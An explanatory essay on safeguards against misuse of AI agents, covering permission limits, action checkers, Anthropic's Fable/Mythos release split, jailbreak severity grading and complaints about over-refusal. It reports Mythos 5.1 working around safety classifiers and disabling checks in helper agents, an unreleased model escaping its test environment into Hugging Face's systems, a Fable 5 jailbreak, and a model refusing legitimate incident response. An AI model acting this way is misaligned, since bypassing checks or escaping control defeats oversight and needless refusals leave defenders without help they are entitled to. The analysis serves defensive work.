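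Actions are also harder to judge than text. A request for ransomware can be recognised as harmful from its wording, but a tap on "confirm" looks the same whether the user is paying their own rent or emptying a relative's account. Telling the two apart requires knowing who owns the phone and what they agreed to, which a screenshot may not show. A harmful task can also consist of ordinary steps, such as opening a customer list, exporting it and attaching it to an email. Cartagena and Teixeira cite earlier work in which such combinations of individually harmless calls succeeded more than 90% of the time.

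An agent may be better at refusing harmful actions if it has to work out the consequences first. *LITMUS* (2026) tested an instruction that told two agents to state the concrete effect of an action, decide whether it was harmful, and refuse if it was. Refusals improved substantially, especially for actions that affect the outside world. Requests to run code generally remained the hardest to judge, and these attacks still succeeded 31.88% of the time on one agent and 14.49% on the other.

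The leading developers' own tests are more favourable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, without the extra production safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of 112 malicious computer tasks and Claude Opus 5 refused 93.75%. Refusal therefore largely carries over to action in these models. But Mythos 5.1 didn't refuse the other 16 tasks, even though nobody needed a clever jailbreak. The card also says that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5, which is a serious weakness in an agent whose user may be lying about whose account is open.

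Anthropic had seen the difference in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model's system card, quoted by The Decoder, concludes that standard alignment training is "likely less effective in GUI settings", meaning graphical interfaces.

### Limited permissions and confirmation

An operator can restrict what an agent is able to do, no matter what its user persuades it to try. For example, an agent without payment credentials can't pay anyone. InfoQ (2026) describes how Anthropic originally ran its Cowork agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. The agent could reach only a folder the user had selected, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. Anthropic later moved part of the agent out of the virtual machine for reliability, but code still runs inside it.

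These limits protect the user from the agent's mistakes, but they protect other people from the user only if someone other than the user sets them. For example, a shop can give its customer-service agent access only to the logged-in customer's orders, so that the customer can't persuade it to reveal another person's address. But someone running an agent on their own computer can usually grant it more access.

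The limits also have to work without the agent's cooperation. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, Claude recognised a manipulation attempt but then tried to read four production passwords and keys. In its written reasoning, it decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". Only the access controls stopped those calls in that run. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found that, in fewer than 0.01% of completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with the checks disabled. It did so to finish the user's task, and a manipulative user could exploit that tendency.

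Human approval suits actions that an agent can't undo. Tenten, a site for software developers, recommends it before any such action, with the target, scope and expected change shown to the approver. This works well against misunderstandings, but it doesn't help if the dishonest user is the one who approves. In An and colleagues' kiosk and fraud cases, approval would have to come from the account's owner, for example through a fingerprint or a code sent to another device. In a company, it could come from a colleague with the authority to approve the payment.

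### Checking each action before it runs

Neither measure helps when a user misuses access that the agent legitimately needs. In that case, an operator can put a separate guardrail between the agent and its tools to check the agent's actions, instead of the prompts and answers that ordinary text classifiers check.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a simple checker, a language model that receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, and the full details of the proposed call. It answers "allow" or "block", and a block ends the task. If the checker crashes or takes too long, the system blocks the call by default. *OSGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to clicks and typing on a screen, but it explains each block to the agent, which can try a different action a limited number of times. This lets agents complete more legitimate tasks, but the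 explanations could also help them find a way to complete illegitimate ones.

Such checkers can recognise most direct misuse. In *ToolSafe* (2026), GPT-4o caught 96.19% of the harmful tool calls in a test set of malicious user requests. Its F1 score of 84.8% implies that about a quarter of the calls it flagged were harmless. Risks that build up over several steps remain difficult. *StepGuard* (2026) attributes 17.5% of one group of a guard model's mistakes to them, slightly less than the 19.8% it attributes to missing the user's malicious intent.

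Fixed rules are an alternative to a language model's judgement. Cartagena and Teixeira wrote rules that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. With a neutral prompt, the share of conversations in which an agent attempted a forbidden call and revealed personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The agents attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the rules, so the protection came entirely from the rules. The rules also flagged 3.8% of test conversations in which the user had asked only for permitted data, and 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, partly because that model tended to fetch more data than it needed.

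Stricter rules can stop direct misuse almost completely, but they may leave the agent useless. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks every tool call using the proof software Lean. In its travel, finance and legal tests, the success rates of direct attacks and harmless tasks both fell to 0.0%. In customer service, the agent still completed 29.0% of harmless tasks.

A user can misuse some agents without any tool call, for example by getting a medical agent to give a manipulated diagnosis or a billing agent to misstate what someone owes. In *LEANGUARD*'s medical tests, the three kinds of direct attack that required a tool call never succeeded with the check in place, but the other five still succeeded 21.4% to 37.0% of the time. So checks on actions can't replace the model's own refusals or a filter on what it writes.

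## Claude Fable and Mythos: one model released under two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model at the same price. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

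Anthropic trains the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, and the previous Mythos refused most malicious computer tasks even without the extra production safeguards. Anthropic still doesn't think those refusals are enough protection for a model released to the general public.

### How the split began

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a handful of organisations because it judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. Less than three months later, it released a public version (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The new model was no less dangerous than the preview, but in the month before launch Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards.

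On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic runs with the US government. Fable passed flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (attempts to train another model on Fable's answers) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 (The Hacker News, 2026).

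Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate for a particular user could differ greatly from that average. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so a biologist would have triggered the safeguards constantly, while a novelist might never have noticed them.

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day with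 a new classifier.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) treats the episode as a plain failure of the guardrails. Anthropic agrees that the bypass worked but calls it minor. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was testing a complaint about its own product, but anyone with Amazon's report could check the result because the other models are widely available.

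Nobody has publicly reported a worse failure from stronger attacks. SecurityWeek reported that an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found none in July either.

Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next version. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

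### What Fable blocks

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The table shows the intended behaviour of Fable 5's classifiers after the model's return in July. Anthropic says this behaviour may change.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block everything |
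| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
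| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Even the prohibited category includes some defensive work. For example, security teams regularly practise evading their own antivirus software. Anthropic blocks such requests anyway because answering them would help attackers much more than it would help defenders.

The cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, theft from cryptocurrency wallets or getting past captchas, although separate classifiers block some of these. A bank that builds a product on Fable therefore can't assume that the cybersecurity classifiers will stop a scammer.

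Reading the text of a request helps least when the request is high-risk and dual-use. A penetration tester and a thief can ask for a way into the same server in the same words, and the difference is whether the owner has agreed. Either could claim to have a contract. A better classifier wouldn't solve this, because it can't tell from the conversation whether the owner agreed.

Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone planning a weapon can describe their work as this kind of research.

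Cybersecurity is still harder to guard than biology, mostly because many more people need help with related work. Anthropic could block nearly all biology requests at launch and still have a useful product for everyone else. It couldn't block nearly all security requests, because finding and fixing flaws is part of ordinary programming, one of the main things people use Fable for.

Anthropic doesn't want to block all searches for vulnerabilities, because it accepts the long-standing view in computer security that reporting them helps defenders more than attackers. It was more willing to block harmless questions in biology, because it considered the possible harm there catastrophic.

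Anthropic narrowed the biology block in August by rewriting the classifier's list of allowed and forbidden content and retraining the classifier on it. It reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model. Fable 5 could then answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, so Fable remained unusable for professional biology research. Anthropic says that without a very broad block at the start, it would have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

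### Which findings trigger extra safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes a procedure that the large developers broadly share. A company names the severe risks, sets a capability threshold for each, tests its models against the thresholds, and adds safeguards once a model could enable serious harm without them. Every member of the Forum lists advanced cyber threats among its key risks.

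Anthropic found that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift" in biology, which it explains as capabilities the person couldn't find anywhere else. This goes further than its 2025 finding that it couldn't rule out significant help from Claude Opus 4. In cybersecurity, it found that Mythos 5 was better at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

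OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI itself judges whether the risks have been sufficiently reduced. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

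Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the company was assuming new models could pose a High risk and planned to rely on layered safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called its safety framework the foundation of its approach. By August, its models had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and it was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

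After an unreleased model got into outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it meant to deploy next, during which staff attacked and strengthened the research environments and extended the monitoring. At that point its largest planned training run was still on hold.

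Refusals and prompt filters help little at this stage because the danger in such a test is what the model does on its own, and testers may have deliberately removed its refusals to measure its abilities. The protection therefore has to come from the environment around the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic use much the same layers of safeguards once a model is public, but adjust them differently for different users. OpenAI can make GPT-6 Astra itself refuse more for suspicious accounts, while Anthropic removes some external safeguards for approved organisations. Because most of the difference between users is then outside the model's weights, Anthropic can change a customer's access without relying on the model to behave differently.

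### Grading a jailbreak

The dispute over Amazon's report was about severity, which neither the government nor the industry had an agreed way to measure. Researchers who report jailbreaks have the same difficulty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers dispute the severity of findings, set their own deadlines for fixing them, and don't promise to act at all.

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, and add up the scores. The total sets a minimum severity, which graders can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

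The Frontier Model Forum's November proposal uses three factors. Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws.

Suppose a researcher spends four months finding a prompt that makes Fable write working exploits for one widely used family of database software. The exploits would save an expert attacker weeks, and no other public model can write them. The prompt works on several types of flaw, but even a skilled user needs about 30 tries each time. The researcher tells only Anthropic.

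| Factor | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Highest score, 4, because it greatly speeds up experts | High |
| Breadth, or scope | Middling: several types of flaw, one family of software | Middling |
| Ease of weaponisation, or deployment | Low: many tries and skilled prompting | Low |
| Discoverability | 0: months of specialist work, and a confidential report | Not a separate factor |

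These ratings are estimates. This jailbreak is probably medium on Anthropic's scale, because it has one very high score and three middling or low ones. It also seems medium on the Forum's factors, though it could rate higher under a system that gives most weight to capability.

If the researcher then posts the prompt on social media, its discoverability score rises to the maximum and Anthropic's rating may rise. Under the Forum's proposal, publication would matter only if "easy to deploy" includes obtaining the prompt. Leaving secrecy out of the rating has some merit, because a secret prompt can become public overnight and make a low rating out of date. But a developer deciding which of two jailbreaks to fix first needs to know which one is already circulating.

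If a free open-weight model became able to write the same exploits, the jailbreak's rating would drop to CJS-0, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example, even if everyone had the prompt. The rating therefore depends heavily on a comparison with other models, and the company making that comparison has an interest in finding them just as capable. Outside testers would need to repeat the comparison.

Anthropic intends to use the grades to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to attack a power grid, it promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. Amazon's bypass would probably have rated zero or close to it on the same scale, yet it led to the loss of both models for more than two weeks. The scale will prevent similar losses only if governments use it too.

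### A common standard for biological misuse

Grading individual jailbreaks doesn't show whether a product's safeguards are adequate overall. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations on how companies should demonstrate that their safeguards against biological misuse are adequate.

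Companies could be compared if developers reported two kinds of results. The first is how their safeguards perform on shared tests, with separate results for each category of biological risk and a false-alarm rate on harmless prompts. The second, reported in a standard form, is how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards.

The third is to report on every major deployment separately, since a company may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers, as with Fable and Mythos. A single safety score for "Claude 5.2" would mislead both groups of users.

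Two more recommendations would have companies specify in advance how safeguards must strengthen as a model becomes more helpful for biological misuse, even before it reaches the next capability tier, and how they will reassess the safeguards after new findings. The last two call for trusted access for vetted researchers and extra oversight wherever a company relaxes the model's restrictions.

In its August update, Anthropic reported an 85% fall in biology-related switches. This is good news for users, but it doesn't show what share of harmless biology questions the new, narrower classifier still blocks. Anthropic also says it checked that this classifier generally still catches harmful content and dual-use research. Publishing how well the old and new classifiers each resist jailbreaks would show whether users gained convenience at the expense of security.

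The GovAI report acknowledges that current tests mostly examine safeguards on the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines "safeguard levels" that would cover all three and show which kinds of attacker a deployment can withstand. For Mythos, these levels would be a more important measure than tests of the model's safeguards alone, because much of its protection comes from restricting who can use it.

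### The objection from defenders

David Bianco of Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, argues in *The safety penalty* (2026) that guardrails designed for the public hinder security teams but not attackers. Security teams need models to unscramble malware or explain a working exploit, and each refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand, possibly in the middle of an attack. Attackers can avoid refusals by choosing an open-weight model that doesn't refuse.

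Bianco's main example comes from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which delayed its response. Hugging Face had the expertise to switch quickly, but Bianco doubts that most organisations do.

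This is one incident, and Bianco doesn't name the model that refused, so it isn't evidence about Fable in particular. Anthropic classes incident response and studying malware as benign. But investigating an attack often involves the attacker's tools, so investigators' requests will tend to look like the ones the classifiers are supposed to block, and a wide safety margin makes mistaken blocks more likely.

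Vetted access is the most direct response because it establishes who is asking, which the conversation alone doesn't show. A security team with Mythos gets the same model with fewer blocks, and approved life scientists can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with more permissive biology safeguards. But teams must apply before they need it, and a small company that has just discovered a break-in can't wait for approval. An approved account is also valuable to steal, which is a good reason to pair access with oversight, as the GovAI report recommends.

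The other reply, from AISI, is that delay has value even if attackers eventually get equivalent models elsewhere. In cybersecurity, while the strongest model is available mainly to defenders, they can find and repair flaws that attackers would otherwise find first.

The delay is worth more the further behind the alternatives are. In the spring, CAISI put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading models, which is enough time to fix a lot of software. Bianco thinks open-weight models have already closed most of the gap in reasoning, and says that when developers banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved to models they run themselves. His objection is weaker for biology, because an attacker can't simply switch models if Anthropic is right that Fable offers help nobody can get elsewhere.

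In cybersecurity, Anthropic's own rule partly accommodates his view. The company wants to block the discovery of flaws only where other widely available models couldn't find them, so it should block less as those models improve. But the safety margin makes it block more. Anthropic defended itself over Amazon's report by showing that Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and then trained a classifier to block the technique in Fable more thoroughly. If Kimi K2.7 can find them, the new classifier kept little from attackers, while honest programmers got more false alarms.

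Bianco advises security teams to record how often their model refuses legitimate work and to have another model ready for when it does. A team could measure the refusal rate before an incident by running old investigations through the model.
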